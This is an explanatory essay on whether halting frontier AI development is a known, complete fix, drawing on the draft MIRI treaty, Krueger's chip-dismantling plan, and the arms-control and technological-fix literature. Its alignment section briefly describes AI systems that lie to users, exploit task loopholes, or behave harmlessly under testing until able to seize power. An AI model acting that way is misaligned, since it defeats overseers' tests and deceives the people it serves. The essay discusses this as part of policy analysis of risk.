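# Is halting frontier AI development a known fix that leaves only a coordination problem?

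## The claim that not building is already a solution

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are in training at a given time. The companies building these systems are openly trying to create superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human at almost all mental tasks. Many researchers worry that people could lose control of such a system and that human extinction could result. One response is to find out how to make very capable AI safe before anyone builds it. Another is a binding halt on making AI more capable, which would apply to everyone who could do so and would let existing safe uses continue.

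Some supporters of a halt also hold that not building frontier AI is a known fix, meaning that it would remove the danger and that people already know how to do it. If they are right, what remains is a coordination problem, in which the parties would all prefer a joint outcome but may fail to reach it because each acts separately.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, makes the claim most plainly in *AI is not inevitable* (Krueger, 2025). It announces a campaigning nonprofit called Evitable and proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Krueger grants that nobody can guarantee this will happen, but he thinks "the barriers here are political, not technical," because scaling up AI takes concentrated supply chains, enormous investment and government support, which give governments many ways to intervene. He also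 thinks the politics could be easier than with nuclear weapons, because superintelligence does not exist yet. He suggests that the United States would have reacted very differently if North Korea had been trying to build the world's first nuclear weapon rather than just its own first.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the control of superhuman AI for two decades, makes a more guarded version of the claim. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (ASI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a halt led by the United States and China. They believe it would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today", but say the political will for it does not yet exist. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) kept the same wording, including "today",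 when the paper appeared in conference proceedings eight months later, in July 2026, although they warn in the same abstract that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a popular account from May 2026, is bolder. It describes the race to superintelligence as a coordination problem and says that "the international community knows how to solve this kind of problem", with nuclear nonproliferation as the model. Scher (2025), the treaty's lead author, was more careful in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the paper came out. Scher argued that the treaty would work if countries implemented it, but warned listeners not to take the arms-control precedents to mean "We totally know how to do this." Scher described methods for checking what AI chips are doing as early-stage research, and called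 policing a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

### How developers make frontier AI

A frontier model is a neural network that turns an input into an output using hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, developers feed the network huge amounts of data, such as text and computer code, and an automated procedure, rather than an engineer, repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the outputs score better. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

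Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and can last months. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. MIRI cites a 2025 estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) each. GPT-4 was the first.

People who want a halt talk so much about chips because the chips that supply AI's computing power are hard to hide in bulk and have a narrow supply chain. One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, draws about as much electricity as an average home, so Scher compares a data centre with 50,000 of them to a town. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the machines TSMC needs come only from the Dutch company ASML. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make the central component,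 though he labels this speculative.

If governments froze the supply of chips and did nothing else, AI would still improve through algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large training runs.

Halting development is simpler while nobody has trained a dangerous model, because governments can forbid large training runs and let people keep using the models they have. Once somebody has trained one, just running it could do harm, so governments would have to control inference too. Scher and colleagues say this would take more invasive measures than their agreement contains. Krueger adds in a later post, *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, that people could gain capability without any new training by using existing models to speed up AI research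 or by giving them better tools.

### What alignment is, and why many think it unsolved

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend. It is hard partly because of how training works. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, describes AIs as "grown" rather than designed. Developers can reward good behaviour, but they have no method for putting a particular goal into the network or confirming that it is there.

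MIRI divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment is getting the system to have the chosen goal at all, which MIRI regards as the more basic difficulty. MIRI illustrates this with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. A trained AI might likewise acquire goals that match its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them later.

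Testing helps less than people might hope, because a system that would seize power only when it had a real chance of succeeding would look harmless in every test where it had no such chance. The first informative test might therefore be one in which the system could succeed, with catastrophic results.

Scher and colleagues also point out that users can still find inputs that get around existing models' restrictions, and that models sometimes exploit loopholes in a task or lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI. It set up a team to find one and disbanded the team ten months later. This suggests that developers have trouble with the easier versions of the alignment problem, which is a poor sign for the harder ones, though it doesn't prove that alignment is impossible.

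Estimates of the danger vary widely. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. The case for a halt requires only that alignment is unsolved now and that superintelligence might arrive before anyone solves it. It does not depend on the higher figure or on alignment being hopeless, and Krueger himself writes that alignment is "not doomed".

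### The argument in four steps

With that background, the claim that not building is already a solution comes down to this:

1. The danger comes only from systems that nobody has yet built.
2. If nobody builds them, the danger does not arise.
3. Everyone already knows how not to build them.
4. So no unsolved research problem stands in the way, only the task of getting everyone to refrain.

The claim is appealing because alignment requires a discovery that may not come in time, while not building seems to require none. Premise 2 is close to true by definition. Premise 1 is about the present state of AI, so it could stop being true. In August 2025 Scher said that, to his knowledge, nobody had trained a dangerous model. By November 2026 Amodei was describing AI as overtaking humans in one domain after another. That description implies a smaller gap between the systems people would keep and the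 ones they would have to forbid, though it doesn't imply that a model able to take over already exists.

Critics make four main replies:

- Nobody can yet check compliance well enough, which counts against step 4, because finding ways to check is itself an unsolved research problem.
- Capability spreads anyway as chips accumulate and methods improve, which counts against premise 3, because the list of things people must refrain from keeps growing.
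- A halt gives up the benefits of advanced AI, which leaves all four steps standing but denies the unstated assumption that removing one danger is enough to make a measure a solution.
- People will need alignment in the end, which counts against premise 2, because the danger stays away only for as long as nobody builds, and a halt may not last.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think racing ahead is worse. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions may include an alignment field with a years-long record of success and a consensus that its methods work. So for MIRI, a halt gives researchers time to solve the alignment problem. Supporters can claim that a halt is "technically sufficient to forestall" superintelligence without claiming that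 it is a complete technical solution to the risk.

Krueger's version avoids some of the difficulties, but only by requiring a drastic halt. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, he sets the political challenges aside and lists technical ones, such as chips that go missing from a shipment, secret factories, and computations that look innocent individually. He concludes that governments should dismantle the supply chain, since a country that broke the agreement would then need years to rebuild it, giving the others time to respond. The barriers therefore look most nearly political when the halt is most drastic, while a milder halt that keeps the chips running for safe uses leaves more technical problems to solve.

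### What hangs on the label

Whether the remaining problem is technical or political affects where money and talent should go. If a complete fix exists and only the will to use it is missing, another alignment researcher adds little, but another campaigner or diplomat might add a lot. One donor to Evitable reasoned similarly on its fundraising page, writing that the best hope of avoiding extinction is political will for an international moratorium, and that public awareness is a neglected way to build it. Krueger has called many existing safety research methods "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would help at present, because too few people could tell a sound solution from a fatal one.

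The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this goes too far. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), he calls political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint and supports significant effort to build it. But he rejects the advice to give up on technical safety work and turn almost entirely to advocacy. He thinks restraint is valuable largely because it gives safety research more time, so dropping the research would waste much of the benefit of a halt. He also expects a stop lasting decades to be hard to sustain, and if it ended early, people would need whatever alignment methods they had developed by then.

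A second reason not to read "political" as "no more research" is that, by Scher's own account, checking chips is an open engineering problem, and governments may be slow to sign an agreement they cannot check. Even someone who cared only about achieving a halt would therefore have reason to fund technical work, though on verification (ways for one party to become justifiably confident that another is keeping an agreement) rather than alignment.

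Krueger, MIRI and Katja Grace, a researcher at the organisation AI Impacts, come closest to making the claim. Krueger argues in *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* that once people take the danger seriously, they will prefer a simple stop to elaborate regulation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier paper on avoiding extinction says that only an "off switch" for AI development, probably followed by a long halt, keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptable. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what is so hard, given that several of the people leading the race say AI is a huge danger and could simply talk to one another and to China's leader. Carlsmith wants both restraint and alignment research. Others would slow development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei (2026),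 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants to slow down, but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His first reason reflects doubt that everyone would stop, while the other two would count against a halt even if every country kept to it.

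## What counts as a known and complete fix

Step 3 of the argument, that everyone already knows how not to build dangerous AI, is true of each developer individually. A laboratory that wants to stop can cancel its training runs tomorrow without any scientific discovery. It doesn't follow that anybody knows how to make all the laboratories stop. "Nobody builds it" describes an outcome, and a known fix also requires a procedure, meaning steps that some person or government could take and that would bring about that outcome.

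The biologist Garrett Hardin illustrated the gap in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) with an imaginary pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly the whole gain (+1 in Hardin's accounting) but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share that loss. So each of them keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Every herdsman knows how to stop adding animals, but none has a way to make the others stop too.

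Supporters of a halt propose procedures as well as an outcome. MIRI's draft treaty is a procedure, at least on paper, and so is Krueger's plan to dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments know how to close factories and how to ban companies on their own territory from training models. But the chip checks the treaty relies on are at an early stage, and nobody has a reliable way to get rival governments to sign. Step 3 therefore holds for a single developer, and more or less for a willing government at home, but nobody has shown that it holds worldwide.

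One objection is that outcomes sometimes come about without any procedure. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because almost nobody would gain by it. It also lists valuable technologies that people have left alone or pursued slowly, such as the genetic manipulation of humans, which countries barely pursue despite having no explicit agreement about it. Likewise, if superintelligence would ruin whoever built it, people would have no reason to build it.

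This is a fair point, and it suggests that a halt might need less machinery than MIRI proposes. But the argument holds only if potential builders believe that building would be against their interests. Grace acknowledges that they may not, because they could be wrong about the danger, or the harm could come late enough that a chance at scientific success seems worth it. The heavy investment in AI suggests that many builders do not believe it.

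### The triviality objection

Any harm that people cause by doing something would end if they all stopped doing it, so the claim about AI may be true only in the sense that it is true of every such harm. Not burning fossil fuels would remove the main cause of climate change, and a world without nuclear weapons could not have a nuclear war. People know how to leave coal in the ground and take warheads apart, yet hardly anyone would say that either problem has a complete solution and that only the will to use it is missing. A known and complete fix therefore requires more than a description of the outcome.

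Defenders of the claim can reply that AI is different because the dangerous systems do not exist yet, few organisations could build them, and nobody's livelihood currently depends on them. The strength of this reply depends on how far each point holds in late 2026.

The dangerous AI that a halt is meant to prevent still does not seem to exist, though this is less clear than it was in 2025. This matters because a halt would require states to forgo something nobody has, whereas nuclear disarmament requires them to give up weapons they own and rely on. But AI may become dangerous before it becomes superintelligent. *AI Survival Stories* describes a future in which millions of roughly human-level AIs control large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think conflict between these AIs and humans could end in destruction simply because there would be so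 many AIs. If so, whether dangerous AI exists depends partly on how widely people deploy AI, not just on whether somebody has trained one especially capable model.

The strongest point in the reply is that few organisations could make frontier AI. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought that much of a problem's difficulty comes from the number of people who must act differently. Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, contrasted persuading many people to drive more carefully with the Manhattan Project, which was comparatively simple to mobilise once President Roosevelt had decided on it. Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, similarly argued that cutting energy demand means persuading millions of people to turn off lights and insulate homes, while supply involves "far fewer, but more powerful actors". Halting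 frontier AI is much more like restricting supply by this measure, since almost all the chips pass through a few companies. However, the few actors here include the governments of the United States and China, and no higher authority can make them comply. The number of actors will also grow as chips accumulate and training methods improve.

The part about livelihoods is the weakest. It holds in the narrow sense that no hospital or power station runs on superintelligence. But many researchers, chip designers and investors already earn money from making AI more capable, or expect to. A halt that kept existing systems running would spare users but still hurt the incomes of these people. Cappelen and colleagues also warn that people could reach "points of no return" as they build AI more deeply into their lives and economies and find further development harder to resist.

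So the reply gives good reason to think that abstaining from superintelligence would be easier than abstaining from fossil fuels, but it doesn't provide a procedure for abstaining. Since all three differences are likely to shrink, it is a better argument for stopping soon than for the claim that people already know how to stop.

### Restraint as the alternative to a technical solution

The idea that some problems have no technical solution comes from the nuclear arms race. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, and Herbert York, a former chief scientist at the Pentagon, observed that American military power had grown steadily since soon after the Second World War while American security had shrunk. In the early 1950s a Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties. By 1964 the figure was about 100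 million, and the Soviet Union's position was worse. They concluded that "this dilemma has no technical solution."

Wiesner and York's main example was missile defence. An attacker could easily have ten times as many missiles as there were important targets, and one warhead on each target would be enough. A defence that stopped 90% of the missiles would therefore still fail. The United States designed Nike-Zeus to shoot down incoming warheads one at a time, but abandoned it after the designers of offensive missiles came up with decoys and rockets that released several warheads. Wiesner and York thought work on defence was the best way to get people to invent the devices that defeated it.

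Wiesner and York were still optimistic because they saw a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, with policing and inspection, as a way out that could lead to disarmament. They treated agreed restraint as the alternative to a technical solution, so calling a halt to AI development a complete technical solution contradicts their use of the phrase.

Hardin took up their phrase four years later and defined a technical solution as one that requires "a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences" and little or no change in people's values. His example of a problem without one is how to win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who understands the game. You can hit the opponent, falsify the records or refuse to play, but Hardin counts all of these as abandoning the game. A halt amounts to refusing to play, so it isn't a technical solution by his definition, though it may well be the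 wise choice (Hardin remarks that most adults refuse to play noughts and crosses).

Hardin's remedy for the overgrazed pasture was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes, parking fines and laws against robbing banks. He thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who respond to them lose out to people who don't. A binding halt fits this remedy quite well, and Hardin's argument supports Krueger and MIRI in wanting governments to impose one rather than rely on companies' promises. But he also noted that a prohibition is easy to legislate but not necessarily easy to enforce, and that people would still have to invent ways to keep the enforcers honest. His own subject was population growth, and he wanted everyone to give up the freedom to have as many children as they chose, which shows how much an agreement to coerce can cover.

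Beryl Crowe answered Hardin in 1969, complaining that natural scientists were handing their insoluble problems to politics while social scientists were finding that many of the same problems, including atomic war, had no current political solution either. Crowe doubted Hardin's assumptions that people could agree on how to weigh competing values, that they could agree on coercion and make it work, and that administrators would keep protecting the commons. Crowe wrote that public outcry typically creates a regulatory agency, the public then relaxes, and organised interests gradually turn the agency to their own ends. A body that could decide when AI development may resume would be an obvious target for the same treatment.

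The word "only" in step 4 implies that people already know how to do the political part, but political problems can also require inventions. In 1978, Weinberg expected technology to deal with the theft of nuclear material by small groups, but he wrote that people would have to invent political and institutional mechanisms to deal with the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

### Technological fixes and the three rules

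Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" for a way of resolving a social problem with "little or no alteration of social behavior". Safer cars are a fix for road deaths because they protect people who keep driving badly. He suggested that the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a fix for war because it frightened leaders into peace without making them any better. He told a colleague that the "neat trick" was to convert social problems into technological ones (Johnston 2018, *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*).

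The argument for a halt does the reverse, converting a technological problem, alignment, into a social one. This could be worthwhile, but in Weinberg's experience technological problems are easier to solve than social ones.

Some halts would be closer to a technological fix than others. Johnston retells a favourite story of Howard Scott, who led a 1930s movement that wanted engineers to run society. Laws, policing and public education had failed to stop passengers falling from the crowded running boards of streetcars, so engineers built streetcars without platforms to stand on. Krueger's proposal to dismantle the chip factories is partly similar. Nobody would have to persuade each researcher and company not to train a larger model, but somebody would still have to persuade governments to dismantle the factories.

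Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, and the economist Richard Nelson later tried to say when a technological fix is likely to work. *Three rules for technological fixes*, which they published in *Nature* in 2008, compares vaccination, where research has brought great progress, with teaching children to read, where it has not. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives the rules as follows:

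1. The technology largely embodies the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
2. People can judge its effects by relatively unambiguous and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery even though at least two of them were not met. Almudi and colleagues think the rules are useful mainly for screening out unpromising routes.

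A halt does well on cause and effect in one respect, because systems that nobody builds cannot do harm. But a treaty does nothing until inspectors, courts and governments act on it. A vaccine itself produces the effect, which is why vaccination works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. Sarewitz and Nelson say that results are much harder to improve when people have to apply knowledge through incentives, organisations and public policy. A lack of chip factories is more like a vaccine than a legal limit on training runs is, because its effect depends less on institutions.

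The rule about clear criteria is harder to meet. A successful halt would look the same as an unnecessary one, because in both cases no disaster would follow. Doctors can compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, but we would have no second world where development continued to compare with ours. The longer a halt worked, the more people might reasonably wonder whether they needed it. Inspectors could measure compliance more easily than benefit, for example by counting known chips, though they would learn little about hidden ones that way.

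For a standardised core, governments could adapt arms inspection and customs routines to chips, but nothing comparable exists for policing research ideas. Overall, a halt looks partly promising under these rules, and more so the more it relies on hardware. Alignment would hardly do better, since researchers have no agreed test for it and no standard method that reliably works on very capable systems. The rules therefore give no reason to prefer alignment research to a halt, but they do count against calling a halt a fix that people already have.

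Sarewitz and Nelson applied the rules to climate change and favoured research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-emission energy. Air capture would remove the gas whatever people burned. "Stop burning fossil fuels" and "stop building AI" both still require people to change their behaviour.

### A ban as one of four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these premises is false, and they describe four main ways that could happen. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. In the alignment story, powerful AIs exist but have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. In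 the oversight story, some powerful AIs have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Survival takes only one success, so the probability of destruction is the probability that all four fail:

P(destruction) = (1 − t)(1 − b)(1 − a)(1 − o)

Here t, b, a and o are the chances that the technical plateau, the ban, alignment and oversight succeed, each assuming that the ones before it have failed. A guaranteed and permanent ban would make b equal to 1 and the risk zero, whatever the other values were. In an illustrative example from Cappelen and colleagues, an enthusiast for a ban thinks it the most likely of the four to succeed but still gives it only a 30% chance. With 5% for a technical plateau, 20% for alignment and 10% for oversight, the enthusiast's estimate of the risk of destruction is 48%.

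A low value of b does not by itself refute Krueger or MIRI, whose claim is only about what a halt would do if governments imposed it. Some objections to a ban are reasons to doubt that it will happen. Cappelen and colleagues argue that there is no global consensus on the danger, and they quote Amodei saying, in an interview well before his call for a slowdown, that "we don't have an emergency". They also argue that companies and governments are strongly tempted to build, and that each party in the race could gain vast rewards while everyone shares the risk, so none can end the race by stopping alone. A supporter of a ban could accept all of this and still say that only will and coordination are missing.

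Two other objections are about the ban itself. First, a ban that allowed today's systems but not more powerful ones would have a fuzzy boundary. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer, and Cappelen and colleagues even consider banning artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. Second, they want a ban to protect humanity for thousands of years, but none of the precedents they discuss has shaped a technology for anywhere near that long. A supporter who wants a halt only until researchers solve alignment can reject the thousand-year standard, but the halt is then only part of the solution.

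Cappelen and colleagues see three paths to a ban. Humanity might reflect and decide that powerful AI is too dangerous, AI systems might persuade people to ban it, or accidents might frighten governments into acting. These are mostly things that could happen rather than steps anyone could take. The closest to a procedure is "accident leveraging", their term for working to ensure that an accident leads to a ban. They think an accident would be more likely to lead to one if it was large, if AI had clearly caused it, and if nobody could easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. This implies that safety work that prevents smaller accidents might also make a ban less likely. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but a plan that works best after a disaster is hardly a fix that is available now.

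### Five tests for a halt

A known and complete fix has to work if people carry it out, they have to know how to carry it out, and it has to leave them without the original problem or one as bad. Together with the difficulties above, this gives five tests:

1. It removes the danger if everyone obeys. A halt comes close to passing by definition, provided that the rules cover every route to dangerous AI and not just large training runs.
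2. Others can detect breaches. Wiesner and York wanted inspection alongside a test ban for this reason, and without it a party that obeys cannot tell whether its rivals do.
3. It holds as technology advances. The missile designers' decoys defeated Nike-Zeus before the system was in service, and better training methods could likewise outrun a fixed limit on computing power.
4. Its cost does not defeat its purpose. Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend "to replace one social problem with another", and a halt could do the same if enforcing it required a tyranny or if its costs drove countries to abandon it.
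5. It lasts, or it leads to something that does. Weinberg thought the greatest merit of a fix might be that it buys time, which is also how MIRI sees a halt. Time is valuable only if people do something with it.

The fifth test is very hard for a permanent ban to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban had a 1% chance of collapsing each year. It would have about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a thousand. Weinberg cited the Dutch dikes, which dedicated professionals have maintained for about a thousand years, as evidence that institutions can last. But the sea constantly reminds the Dutch why they need the dikes, and a successful ban would provide no such reminder.

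Changing a halt to pass one test can also make it harder to pass another. Banning all machine learning would be easier to police than banning only the most powerful systems, because breaches would be easier to recognise and there would be less room for new methods that get around the rules. But it would mean giving up far more, and would probably be harder to agree on. The same version of a halt therefore has to pass all five tests.

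Failing a test would not make a halt a bad idea. Hardin complained that people reject reforms as soon as they find a flaw, as though the alternative were perfect or doing nothing had no consequences. Continuing to build frontier AI is also a policy, and it doesn't pass the five tests either.

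## How a halt would work

The most detailed design for a full halt is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and is specific enough to criticize, although they describe its numbers as guesses that would need further study. The draft limits the size of training runs, the location and use of chips, and some kinds of research, because governments can measure or observe these. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

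The United States and China would lead the coalition through a council, initially as its only members. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the rules. The technical body's director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

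The coalition would also have to stop everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Limits on training

The rules depend on how much computation a training run uses:

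- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must give the technical body access to their code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers can train models without telling anyone.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many were open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Governments can't realistically take these back, but they could try to stop people from heavily modifying them.

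The 10²⁴ FLOP limit was already below the frontier when Scher and colleagues proposed it. They estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. According to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI released that model in March 2023, and it exceeds the limit by a factor of about twenty.

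Developers don't publish enough to show exactly how large the biggest training runs of late 2026 are. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that pace has held since GPT-4, the largest run would now use several times 10²⁷ FLOP, which is thousands of times the limit.

Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because they wanted a buffer against better training methods. People could keep using the larger models they already had. Delay shrinks the buffer, though, because a training run just under the limit produces a more capable model each year.

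The technical body could grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director judged safe, subject to a veto by either council member. An exemption could even allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. That condition could cause many disputes, because a method developed for one application may work for many.

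### Finding and watching the chips

Governments can't enforce a training limit without knowing where the chips are. Under the draft, nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 H100 chips) outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Companies could still own larger clusters. Big data centres would stay where they were and admit inspectors, while smaller clusters above the limit would move into shared buildings and their owners would use them remotely.

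The number 16 makes more sense with some arithmetic. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40% of its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 16 chips running continuously would perform

16 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP per year.

At that rate they would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, and 50% of peak speed. Their estimate is safer for planning, since someone breaking the rules would presumably use the fastest method available. Either way, training a banned model from scratch on a permitted cluster would take years.

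Modifying an existing model would be much quicker. On the same assumptions as the two-year figure, 16 chips would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about ten weeks. So the cap on unmonitored chips would do little to enforce that limit, and governments would have to rely mostly on the law and informants.

Larger hidden clusters would be far more dangerous, and the draft's timetable for finding them reflects this:

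| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding clusters this large |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the very largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. The very largest are the easiest to find, since they show up on satellite images and their owners often announce them. The treaty text is stricter than the timetable and gives countries 120 days to locate and move every cluster of more than 16 chips. That looks optimistic, since Scher and colleagues themselves expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

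Governments would look for chips by combining compulsory reporting with manufacturers' sales records, electricity data, interviews with technicians and sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100 chips into China.

Inspectors would also follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. Factories that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the coalition could not normally buy any. The council could cap yearly production so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the coalition.

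At the monitored sites, inspectors would have to tell training from inference. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of operators' declared work. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so slow connections would prevent people from training new models but still let them run existing ones. Where inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

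### Why the draft restricts research as well

If a halt limited only chips, algorithms could keep improving. Limits on research alone would let companies apply existing methods to larger and larger training runs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. Ordinary consumer computers might eventually be enough, and monitoring data centres would then no longer work.

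The draft would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI;
- methods for spreading a training run across scattered chips, or for evading the limits in some other way;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last two would be useful even when inspectors are already tracking every new chip. A more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

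Countries would not be allowed to fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited categories. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because the number of important researchers is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. However, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have basic skills in the field. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but could easily miss a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers, because research ideas leave no physical or commercial evidence comparable to power lines or sales records.

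### Enforcement and withdrawal

A country accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the draft requires every council member to agree to each inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to gather their own intelligence as well, and a veto would make the other side suspicious.

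If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members could also restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, including in countries that never joined. A country that did this would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Members seem much more likely to take such action against a small country than against the United States or China.

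A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its larger clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to race would have little reason to comply. If it expelled the inspectors while it still had 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about three hours and match GPT-4's training run in a little over two days. Superintelligence would take longer, though nobody knows how much, and the government might first have to replace any slow cables.

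Scher and colleagues accept that this could leave other countries too little time to respond. They discuss switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. They left both out of the draft, which relies instead on verification and the threat of enforcement.

### Removing the chips

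To prevent a quick restart, Krueger would remove AI chips and the factories that make them. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), he extends this plan to much of the industry that supplies those factories. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in unrecorded chips. Countries would still have to check on one another, and Krueger thinks they might need to monitor people who used to work in the industry.

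This would stop the training of new frontier models and, without data centres full of AI chips, probably most use of existing models too. Krueger argues that consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. That seems too optimistic, because some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips. Closing those factories could therefore reduce the supply of new phones as well as slow their improvement.

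Scher and colleagues estimate that a country starting without AI chips or a supply chain might need a decade or more to build them. The work would also be easy to notice. Krueger points out that no individual TSMC employee knows how to make the company's most advanced chips, because the knowledge is spread across the team. This has helped protect TSMC from Chinese industrial espionage and would make a dismantled factory hard to recreate.

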